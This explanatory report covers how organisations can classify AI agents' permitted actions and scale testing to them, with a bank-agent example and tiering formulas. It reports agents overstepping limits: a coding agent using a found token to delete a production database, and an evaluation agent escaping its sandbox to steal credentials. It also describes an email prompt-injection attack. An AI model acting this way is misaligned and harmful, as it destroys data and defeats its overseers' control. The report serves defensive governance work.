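# Scaling validation and testing effort to the actions an AI agent can take

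## Agents, permitted actions and proportionate testing

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal. A chatbot answers a complaint about a late fee with text, while an agent can look up the account, refund the fee and email the customer. Organisations that deploy agents increasingly sort them into tiers by what they are allowed to do, from reading records to moving money or changing live business systems. They ask for more testing, more independent review and a slower release at higher tiers, where a wrong action could do more harm.

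### Tools, credentials and permissions

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an agent, but their working definitions overlap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that act within an environment.

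A tool is a function, program or interface through which the agent reads or changes something outside itself. Vendors also call tools "plugins", "skills" or "extensions". The model produces a request, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. To reach another system, the tool usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies the caller to a database or payment system. A permission is an action that system allows the caller to take. The credential matters more than the tool's description, because a tool built for reading may connect through a login that also allows deletion.

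In a hypothetical but typical case, a bank's AI customer-service agent can read customers' accounts, write notes in the case file, email customers, refund fees of up to $50 and release wire transfers. The bank could give the agent a separate, narrow credential for each task or a single login with access to everything. The single login is easier to set up but much harder to contain.

Suppose the agent misreads the bank's fee policy. If it only advises, an employee has a chance to catch the wrong answer, but if it acts, the refund has already gone out by the time anyone looks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, places the shift from advising to acting in the middle of a five-level scale, where failures become "actions rather than advice". Advice can also do harm, but only when a person acts on it.

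How much the missing checkpoint matters depends on reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action's effect. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository, which keeps earlier versions, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. The bank agent's actions span much of the same range. An employee can correct a case note in a minute, but a sent email stays in the customer's inbox, and the bank may never recover money wired to the wrong account.

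### Excessive agency

Security practitioners call the general fault "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's open community list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models, uses the term for the weakness that lets an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to a damaging action. The term applies whatever caused the output. For example, the model may have invented a fact, or an attacker may have planted instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection).

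OWASP attributes excessive agency to three causes. Excess functionality means a tool can do things the job does not require. Excess permissions means the credential grants more access than the job requires, as when a tool for reading a database connects with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Excess autonomy means the agent can take a high-impact action without an independent check.

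The project gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email, for which the developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A read-only mail tool, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would prevent this. A limit on how many messages the agent may send per hour would only reduce the damage.

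The bank agent could have all of these problems at once. Its wire tool might also edit saved payee details, its login might give access to every customer's account instead of only the one belonging to the customer who is asking, and it might release wires without human review. If the $50 refund cap exists only as an instruction to the model, a manipulated model can ignore it, which is why OWASP recommends that the downstream system, here the payment system, decide what to allow. A cap on each refund also doesn't limit the total, so ten thousand mistaken refunds of $50 would add up to $500,000.

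Excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list of security risks for LLM applications, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). According to the project's announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), contributors checked the ranking against thousands of real incidents. An executive at Zenity, one of the project's backers, is quoted there calling excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. This is informed opinion, since the executive gives no figures to support it.

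### Capability, permission and autonomy

Much confusion about agents comes from failing to distinguish what the model is capable of, what the deployed agent is allowed to do, and how much it does without a person. Employers make the same distinctions for their staff without thinking about it. For example, an experienced clerk may be able to judge whether to approve a loan but still need someone else's signature.

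Zheng and colleagues apply the same approach to two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and complete a workflow from a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", which puts it on the fourth of their five capability levels. The company runs it one level lower, with a person monitoring the outcome and approving consequential steps, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. The other system supports engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil only lets it advise, because engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against and cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

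This framework cleanly separates capability from authorisation, but its scale of "allowed autonomy" still combines the actions an agent may take with the amount of supervision it gets, and those can move in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and almost no reach. Another agent may have many tools but stop for the user's view before using them. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), whose lead author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

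The bank therefore needs to find out separately what the model can do, what the bank has allowed the agent to do, and which actions need an employee's approval. The model may be able to write software even if the bank has given the agent nowhere to run code. The agent's permissions include wire transfers, but the bank can change whether an employee must approve each one without changing the model or the permissions.

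According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which record how well an agent performs tasks and not how much it involves its user. Anthropic's usage data suggest that user involvement depends on more than how well the agent performs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone had driven this growth, the figure should have jumped with each new model. It grew smoothly across releases instead, which suggests that other factors, such as users' growing trust, also contributed. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people gave their agents less latitude than the models could have handled. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and the length of a work session is at best a rough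 measure of autonomy.

### Why evidence should rise with consequences

Testing an agent properly is expensive. Someone has to build a realistic copy of the systems it touches, write scenarios, run them often enough for the results to be reliable, and judge what happened. Hiring an outside assessor costs extra. The number of agents is also growing. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building them. A bank that spent equally on testing every permitted action would either waste money on case notes or test wire transfers too little. Proportionate testing requires more evidence when the permitted actions could do more harm.

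Some usage data suggest that proportionate testing is feasible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. If only a small share of actions can have severe consequences, an organisation can concentrate its validation and testing on those actions. However, these estimates should be read with caution because Claude itself made the classifications, the traffic comes from a single provider, close to half of it is software engineering, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

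The 0.8% figure can also mislead, because it counts actions, whereas organisations approve agents. The bank's agent might release only one wire for every thousand accounts it looks up, but the bank would still be approving an agent that can release wires. Judging each call separately also doesn't show what a sequence of calls can do. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they carry out an action that none of them could carry out alone.

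### The rival approaches

A single standard for every agent is simple to apply but hard to set at the right level. Nobody has to classify agents, so nobody can misclassify one or shade its description to get it into a less demanding tier. A uniform standard also copes better with drift. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk changes when its model, tools or credentials change, sometimes without anyone in the institution having decided on it. An agent that met the standard for wire transfers from the start would be less likely to outgrow its testing. But a standard strict enough for wire transfers would be too demanding for most teams building a tool that looks up opening hours, and one that every team could meet would be too weak for wire transfers. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, similarly argues in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder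 before agents get the keys* that "is this AI safe enough?" is the wrong question until one knows what authority the system will have. A light common minimum for every agent, with further requirements for some, keeps part of the benefit of a single standard, and Hsu and colleagues propose something close to it.

Sorting agents by industry or use case captures what a list of actions leaves out, such as who could be hurt, which law applies and what counts as a correct result. When Anthropic had Claude score the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Reading scored higher than writing in this case because of the data involved. But a label like "customer service at a bank" covers both an agent that only looks up balances and one that sends money abroad. Hsu and colleagues therefore record the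 use case separately from the permitted actions, with 52 candidate use cases in finance alone, and base the test on both.

Setting tiers by model capability is the approach most familiar from AI developers. Under OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company rates how dangerous a model's cyber-security skills are. The best argument for this approach is that a list of permissions restricts an agent only as long as the technical limits around it hold. In July 2026 an agent in an internal cyber-security evaluation escaped its test environment, reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and stole credentials. Capability also matters across an organisation because, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns, many agents may share one model, and a flaw in that model then affects all of them at once.

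A capability rating helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is the same whether the model runs in a sealed test environment with read-only access or has live banking credentials. A bank deciding what to test therefore needs to start with the agent's permitted actions, adjust for the data and the people affected, and use the model's capability to judge how far to trust the technical limits placed on it.

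### From a list of actions to a retest

An organisation that works this way first lists every action that the agent's tools and credentials make possible, including actions it isn't meant to take. It groups them into action classes, sets of actions with similar consequences and reversibility (Hsu and colleagues propose twelve), and uses these classes to assign the agent a privilege tier. The tier determines what to test, how many runs to do and who should check the results. An authorised person then approves the deployment with a stated set of permissions. The agent starts with few users, low volumes or its safest actions, and the organisation expands these as evidence comes in. A new model version, tool or credential can invalidate the earlier evidence and require new testing. The World Economic Forum's playbook follows a similar order, from design through deployment to monitoring, and ends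 each phase with a gate where the owners must meet set requirements before moving on.

Most published schemes of this kind are proposals or voluntary guidance. Hsu and colleagues have circulated theirs as a working draft for comment, and the World Economic Forum calls its playbook an early contribution. The ExxonMobil framework builds on a process the company has used for two years, but Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the new autonomy levels across more applications to future work. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a May update that added case studies and industry feedback. Compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance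 Framework For Agentic AI*.

US federal bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", in a sentence that American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* singles out. The bulletin therefore gives a US bank no testing standard for the service agent described above.

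## How actions are classified by their consequences

To list every action an agent can take, an organisation has to break each tool down into its operations and check which ones the credential allows. The bank's mail tool, for example, may be able to search and delete messages as well as send them.

### Documented and effective permissions

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. During a routine job, the agent found a credential that didn't match. It looked for another one, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it worked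 for every operation in Railway's API, including deletion. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, although Railway later recovered the data.

This agent officially worked in a test environment, but it could do anything that the tokens within its reach allowed. An inventory should therefore include the credentials an agent could find as well as those it was given.

Excess access is common in ordinary software too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Microsoft's security guidance on agents describes how this happens. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and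 adds more write access than the fix requires, which few teams later remove.

Unneeded permissions matter more because agents use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* reports an experiment with 11 agents and 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that measures the same tendency without an attacker, finds that part of it occurs because models treat a less powerful tool's lack of some optional feature as a reason to use a stronger tool that has it.

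The labels that come with tools are of limited help. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches the outside world. If the maker leaves a label out, the default is the riskier answer. Under the standard, these labels are only hints, and client software is not supposed to trust them unless they come from a trusted server. A bank would still have to try the operations with the agent's own login.

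### The twelve classes of the Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a detailed set of action classes as part of the Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft from September 2026 for MLCommons, a non-profit known for its AI benchmarks. A Profile is a short document about one deployed agent. It makes a claim that testers can try to disprove, namely that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated classes of action and under stated controls. The draft writes the scope of a deployment D as

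S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy level, O the setting, A⁺ the permitted classes, A⁻ the prohibited classes and C the controls. The claim stops holding if the agent operates outside any of these.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions, case files or policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate or reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
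| A3 Draft for a person | Prepare a memo, code or an email | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Add case notes, open tickets, update customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party, publish | Hard to reverse |
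| A8 Bounded transaction | Place a hold, block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment, settle | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns, attest | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
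| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, give another agent credentials | Increases other risks |

The order of the classes only roughly follows reversibility. In the draft's ratings, an external message (A7) is harder to reverse than a bounded transaction (A8), so a bank that used the class number as a risk score would sometimes rank actions wrongly.

A Profile lists both permitted and prohibited actions. In one of the draft's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests, draft code and open a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. It may not merge the change, deploy it, alter access controls or read secrets. Opening a pull request is only one part of A5, and reading secrets would fall under A1, a class the agent is otherwise permitted. The lists therefore have to name single operations where a whole class would be too broad.

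Testers can check the lists against the agent's credentials. The claim that the agent is limited to the permitted classes of action is false if its credentials allow any other class, even one it has never used. If the policy specifies read-only access but the credentials also allow writing, the Profile has to show the conflict. The Profile also records the source of each important entry, such as a measurement, a configuration file or a statement from the owner, so that readers can tell which permissions were tested and which were only asserted.

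Nobody yet knows whether different people would apply the twelve classes the same way. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question and plan to have reviewers at different institutions classify the same example agents.

### Shorter schemes

Organisations can also group tools by function or by the access they need, as experts noted at a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute. Schemes based on risk often have only three or four classes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) separates reading internal data, reading from external services, reversible writing and irreversible writing. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, a study of when a small model should hand a decision to a larger one, Younesi (2026) uses four risk levels. R0 covers reading, and R1 covers reversible changes with little impact, such as saving a draft. R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy,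 and R3 covers changes that are destructive or otherwise hard to reverse.

A short scheme is quicker to apply and probably easier to agree on. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, used a language model to sort 177,436 published tools into those that perceive, reason or act. Fourteen human reviewers labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. However, "action" in this scheme includes both a case note and a wire transfer, so the label is too coarse for deciding how much testing the bank needs. The four classes in *Recursive Governance* separate case notes from wire transfers, but they group wire transfers with credit decisions and trades, and they have no class for an agent that changes its own permissions.

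Sorting tools by name alone is faster still. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses keywords to divide 968 tools into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk ones. "run-code" is in the medium-risk group and "python_exec" is in the high-risk group, although both names suggest that the tool runs programs.

There is little evidence so far that such labels prevent mistakes. Younesi compared two versions of the handoff rule, one that used the risk level and one that didn't. Both passed the same share of steps to the larger model and completed the same number of tasks. Wrong actions at R2 or above made up 3.8% of steps with the risk level and 5.8% without it, a difference of one step in 52, which Younesi calls too small to be conclusive.

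### The properties that sort actions

Reversibility matters most in the Profile, but it has degrees. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, scores it from 0 to 1 according to what could undo the action:

- An action with an exact inverse keeps its full assigned weight, w.
- If the organisation can only compensate for the action, the score is w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a weight for what compensation fails to restore.
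- If the action is reversible only under some condition, the score is w while the condition holds and 0 afterwards.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how it is carried out. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, which moved them to a less dangerous class without changing the agent. Making an action reversible in this way often takes less effort than more testing.

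How much damage a tool call can do depends on its arguments. Younesi assigns a risk level to each call together with its arguments, because the same deletion tool can remove a few filtered messages or a whole mailbox. The recipient also matters. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm done when an attacker gets an agent to complete an action, rates creating a calendar event at level 2 if the event stays local and level 4 if it includes an external participant.

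These two schemes rank file deletion and file sharing in opposite orders of severity. Younesi puts permanently deleting a file at R3 and sharing one with an outsider for viewing at the less severe R2. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* puts deletion at level 3 and sharing at level 5. Younesi's order makes sense if the main worry is losing data, and the reverse order makes sense if it is disclosing data. A bank with good backups has reason to prefer the reverse order, since it can restore a deleted file but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's details.

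A10 differs from the other actions because of its legal effect. The bank can correct a mistaken report to a regulator, but it has still made a formal statement that it may have to answer for. A11 and A12 are at the end of the list because they change what the agent can do next. An administrator can withdraw a wrongly granted permission in seconds, but this does not reverse a payment that the agent made in the meantime. An agent that can grant itself access to the wire system effectively has A9, even if its Profile does not list it.

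### Classifying the bank agent

The five tools of the bank's customer-service agent fit the Profile's classes as follows. The last column gives examples of what checking the credentials might reveal.

| Tool | Class | Possible extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' accounts | A1 | Accounts of customers who have not contacted the bank |
| Write case notes | A5 | Closing cases (A6) |
| Email customers | A7 | Emailing any address |
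| Refund fees of up to $50 | A8 or A9 | No limit on the daily total |
| Release wire transfers | A9 | Editing saved payee details (A5) |

The bank should treat editing payee details as part of moving funds, because a wrong edit can send the next wire to the wrong account. Such an edit would otherwise count as A5, since it looks like an ordinary update to a customer record.

The refund is harder to classify. It resembles a bounded transaction (A8) because it is small, the money goes to the bank's own customer, and the bank may be able to charge the fee again. But it also resembles a movement of funds (A9), because the agent is executing a payment and the customer may spend the money before anyone notices the mistake.

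The $50 cap limits how much the bank can lose on each refund, but it doesn't affect whether the bank can get the money back, so the cap alone can't settle how the refund is classified. The draft's examples of A8 are a hold, a card block and a trade inside its cancellation window, and in each case the bank can still cancel or lift the action. By that standard, the refund belongs in A8 if it goes to an account at the same bank and stays pending long enough for an employee to cancel it. In *POLAR*'s terms, it would be reversible while that condition holds. A refund that goes straight to a card from another bank would be A9 even if it were for only $5.

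Hsu and colleagues describe a bank that forbids its agents to move funds on their own. If fee refunds were labeled A9, an agent couldn't refund a late fee without an employee. If the bank permitted all of A9 so that agents could make refunds, it would also permit wire transfers. As in the coding example, the bank can avoid both problems by permitting a single operation, in this case fee refunds of up to $50 to the customer's own account, with a daily limit that the payment system enforces. A9 is the safer label until the bank has shown that it can cancel a mistaken refund. Hsu and colleagues expect boundary cases like this one to take up committee time.

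### Shells and browsers

An action list works only if each tool does a limited number of things. With a shell, which runs typed commands, an agent can do almost anything the shell's user account allows. With a web browser logged in as an employee, it can do most of what that employee could do online.

Such general-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools in Stein's data but 45% of downloads. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools drove the increase. Downloads are a rough measure of use, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

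Removing a dedicated tool may not remove the action if the agent still has a general-purpose tool. Stein notes that ChatGPT could reach a user's Google Drive through a Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. If the bank took away the wire tool but left the agent a browser and an employee's password for the payment site, the agent could still release wires.

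For shells, the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends placing the control beneath the agent, in the operating system. A small program that the agent can't alter runs only the commands on an approved list. The list has to specify arguments too, because the command that deletes a temporary folder could delete the whole disk if given a different path. FINOS advises against approving general programming languages such as Python, since they can run any code. Code in those languages should run in a short-lived sandbox with no credentials and, by default, no network access. The sandbox returns a proposed change, and a separate step decides whether to apply it. The bank can then classify each approved command and each proposed change as it would any other action.

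FINOS acknowledges that this leaves gaps. The approved list doesn't cover code that runs inside a program that has already started, and it doesn't limit what the agent can disclose. Browsers are harder to restrict by command because the effect of a click depends on the website. The bank can limit the agent to approved sites and give it accounts with narrow permissions there. If the bank can't restrict a shell or browser this way, it should classify the tool by the worst action possible with the credentials the tool can access.

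### The risk of read-only agents

Nearly every scheme ranks reading lowest. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* assigns all 14 of its read-only tools to level 0. The Profile gives reading no reversibility rating, and it excludes data leaks and theft through security flaws from its scope in a footnote. Yet nobody can reverse a disclosure, and an agent can make one without any special tool, for example by putting one customer's data in its answer to another or in the text of a web search.

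Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, so *Recursive Governance* has good reason to rank external reading above internal reading. A worked example in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) puts a typical tool-using agent in the high-risk group because of the number of systems it can reach and the routes by which data can leave.

Hsu and colleagues partly make up for the low rating by recording the sensitivity of the data separately. The bank can also restrict what the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much a tool returns to the model and blanking out sensitive fields. The bank's account tool could return only the records of the customer in the current conversation, without full account numbers. But the agent must still see the data its task requires. An agent that explains a disputed payment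 has to see the payment, and one that prepares a wire needs the account number.

### Harmless actions that combine

The bank agent may look up an account (A1) and send an email (A7), and together these actions let it send a customer's records to a stranger. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tests whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out, cites earlier research in which attacks using sequences of individually harmless calls succeeded over 90% of the time. The paper's own checks examine each call separately and would miss such sequences. Using another language model to monitor the whole sequence would help, but its verdicts vary from run to run.

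Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's permissions together, because several reasonable roles can add up to a dangerous one. It also advises separate roles or tools for reading and writing. To analyse permissions together, the bank would list the pairs and chains of actions that could leak data or redirect money, and treat each as a single action. The number of chains grows quickly with the number of tools, so the bank can only cover the ones it thinks of.

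The task also matters. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies the packaged instructions and code that extend an agent's abilities, shows that the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. For example, emailing an account statement is fine when the customer asked for it. A fixed list of actions can't capture this distinction, so some researchers derive a narrow set of permissions from each request. *Authorization Architectures* warns that requests can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

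For chains that run across several agents, Hsu and colleagues propose a composite Profile, which records the class of the combined action and the points at which a control could stop it. Testers then have to test the whole system. FINOS recommends dividing risky processes so that no single agent can complete one, and having agents of different types take part in the approval. This division protects the bank only if the agents are independent. If one agent can instruct the rest, or if they all share a model and its flaws, the steps do not act as separate checks. FINOS also calls for human approval above a set level of risk.

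### Tools chosen while the agent runs

Some agents find or select their tools during a task, so nobody can list all their possible actions beforehand. Hsu and colleagues note that published designs for safe deployment assume the list is fixed in advance and no tools are added at runtime. Their draft makes an exception for agents on a shared company platform, which may choose tools from a controlled registry. Institutions with many older systems may be unable to produce a complete list at all. Hsu and colleagues say such deployments should receive close scrutiny whatever their claimed level of autonomy, and ask readers whether the framework should accommodate them or record a gap.

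One proposed remedy is to narrow the agent's choice of tools. *Authorization Architectures* describes AgenTRIM, a system that reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces before deployment and then filters the tools at every step of the task. This reduces what the agent can reach at any moment, but someone must have examined the tools beforehand. There are also no agreed criteria for comparing such systems. *Authorization Architectures* argues that researchers should count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

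Agents have also begun to help write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Most of this is presumably developers' ordinary use of coding agents. But an agent that can write and install tools for its own use can expand what it is able to do, so that ability belongs in A11 even if the first tool it writes can only read data.

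## How an agent is assigned to a tier

An organisation classifies actions one at a time but approves an agent as a whole, so it must combine many properties into one tier. It can base the tier on the worst property, the average or a weighted score. For the bank's customer-service agent, the choice of method changes the tier.

### Going by the worst property

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Hannah Liu and two colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve properties. The table gives plausible scores for the bank agent and for a version that can only look up accounts. The bank agent's scores assume that employees watch it and can step in.

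| Property | Meaning of a 3 | Bank agent | Look-up version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 3 | 1 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 | 3 |
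| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 3 | 1 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.08 | 1.50 |

Liu and colleagues then apply these thresholds:

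- Low risk: every property scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- High risk: any property scores 3, or the agent is fully autonomous.

The bank agent qualifies as high-risk on four separate grounds. Under these thresholds, the average can't separate medium risk from low risk, although Liu and colleagues say they keep it for that purpose. If every property scores 1, the average is exactly 1. A single 2 makes the agent medium-risk whatever the average, and a single 3 makes it high-risk. The bank would get the same tier without calculating the average. Another clause raises "borderline" agents to medium risk if they have a moderate level of autonomy, but the thresholds leave no borderline cases.

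Under the rule about 3s, the look-up version is also high-risk because it serves the public and reads regulated data, so removing the wire tool doesn't lower its tier. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and rated four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Controls for the high tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and possibly board approval. A bank that applied all of these to a tool that looks up balances would nearly have a single standard for every agent.

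Liu and colleagues discuss whether their rule is too strict. They note that hospitals in Britain's National Health Service adopted speech technology despite its high-risk features, and that it has made clinical work more efficient. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't show that every agent with a single 3 needs the same controls. The bank could keep the rule and divide the top tier, for example by separating agents that can do something irreversible from those that only read sensitive data.

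### Averaging the properties

If the bank used the average alone and divided the range from 1 to 3 into three equal parts, the high tier would start at 2.33. The bank agent would be medium-risk and the look-up version low-risk.

An average separates the two agents, but it lets low scores on harmless properties offset the risk of wire transfers. An agent could have the worst score on seven of the twelve properties and still average only 2.17. In Liu and colleagues' examples, physical agents such as self-driving cars average 1.92, even though they score 3 for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility.

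The result also depends on which properties are on the list. Four of the twelve concern data or memory, while only two, action authority and reversibility, describe the action itself. Equal weights therefore give data and memory twice as much influence as the action, although nobody decided that they should have more.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score at least makes that choice explicit. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of agents' actions, combines scores and weights into one normalised figure per action. The bank would still have to derive one tier from the figures for its agent's five tools.

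In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj compute a score for the whole agent:

R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

- I is impact, from 1 to 10, meaning the most financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause.
- A is autonomy, from 1 for an agent that needs approval for every action to 5 for one whose individual actions nobody reviews.
- T is the sum of the tools' weights, which run from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible writing. It can't exceed 20.

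The highest possible score is 38. An agent below 15.2 is in the lowest tier and an agent at 28.5 or above is in the highest. (Narayanan and Nagaraj number their tiers the other way round, so their "Tier 1" is the riskiest.)

The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's examples is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its tools add up to 60 × 0.5 = 30, which the cap reduces to 20:

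R = 0.6(2 × 1) + 0.4(20) = 1.2 + 8 = 9.2

This correctly puts the indexer in the lowest tier. If the formula added the uncapped 30 to I × A, the indexer would score 32, which the authors say would wrongly rank it near the top. Tools can add at most 8 points, so they can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier by themselves. But the cap also hides important differences, since 40 read-only tools and four wire-transfer tools both give a T of 20.

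The bank agent's T is 18 if its emails and refunds count as irreversible. With an impact of 10, its tier depends entirely on supervision:

| Supervision | A | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 5 | 37.2 | Highest |
| Only exceptions go to a person | 4 | 31.2 | Highest |
| A person reviews the logs daily | 3 | 25.2 | Middle |
| A person can intervene before a time limit | 2 | 19.2 | Middle |
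| A person approves every action | 1 | 13.2 | Lowest |

A daily review is enough to take the agent out of the highest tier, even though an employee who reads the log the next day can't stop a wire transfer that has already gone out. No agent with an autonomy of 3 or less can reach that tier, because even with maximum impact and T it scores at most 26.

The result is stranger for an agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 1 and a T of 20. It scores 0.6(10 × 1) + 0.4(20) = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier with the document indexer. Strictly, the paper's definitions rule out this combination, because its benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit-decision system with no human confirmation, while an autonomy of 1 means that a person confirms everything.

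Correcting the inconsistency lowers the score further, to 11. The benchmark for an impact of 5 is an agent that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, so human approval now reduces both impact (I) and autonomy (A). An agent with an autonomy of 1 stays in the lowest tier whatever impact the bank chooses.

A low score might fairly estimate the remaining risk if the approver reliably catches mistakes, but it is not a defensible basis for deciding what to test. Narayanan and Nagaraj require tests for prompt injection and for extreme tool inputs in the highest tier, but only checks on the overall distribution of outputs in the lowest. The bank would therefore skip the tests that could show whether an attacker can get a misleading wire request past the employee.

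Multiplying every factor makes the score even more sensitive to supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), also from the Alliance, explains that the score is the product of these four ratings. The score is 1 for a simple content helper and 48 for an agent that can change access policies in live systems. An approval step that halves the autonomy rating also halves the score, even though the agent's access to the payment system is unchanged.

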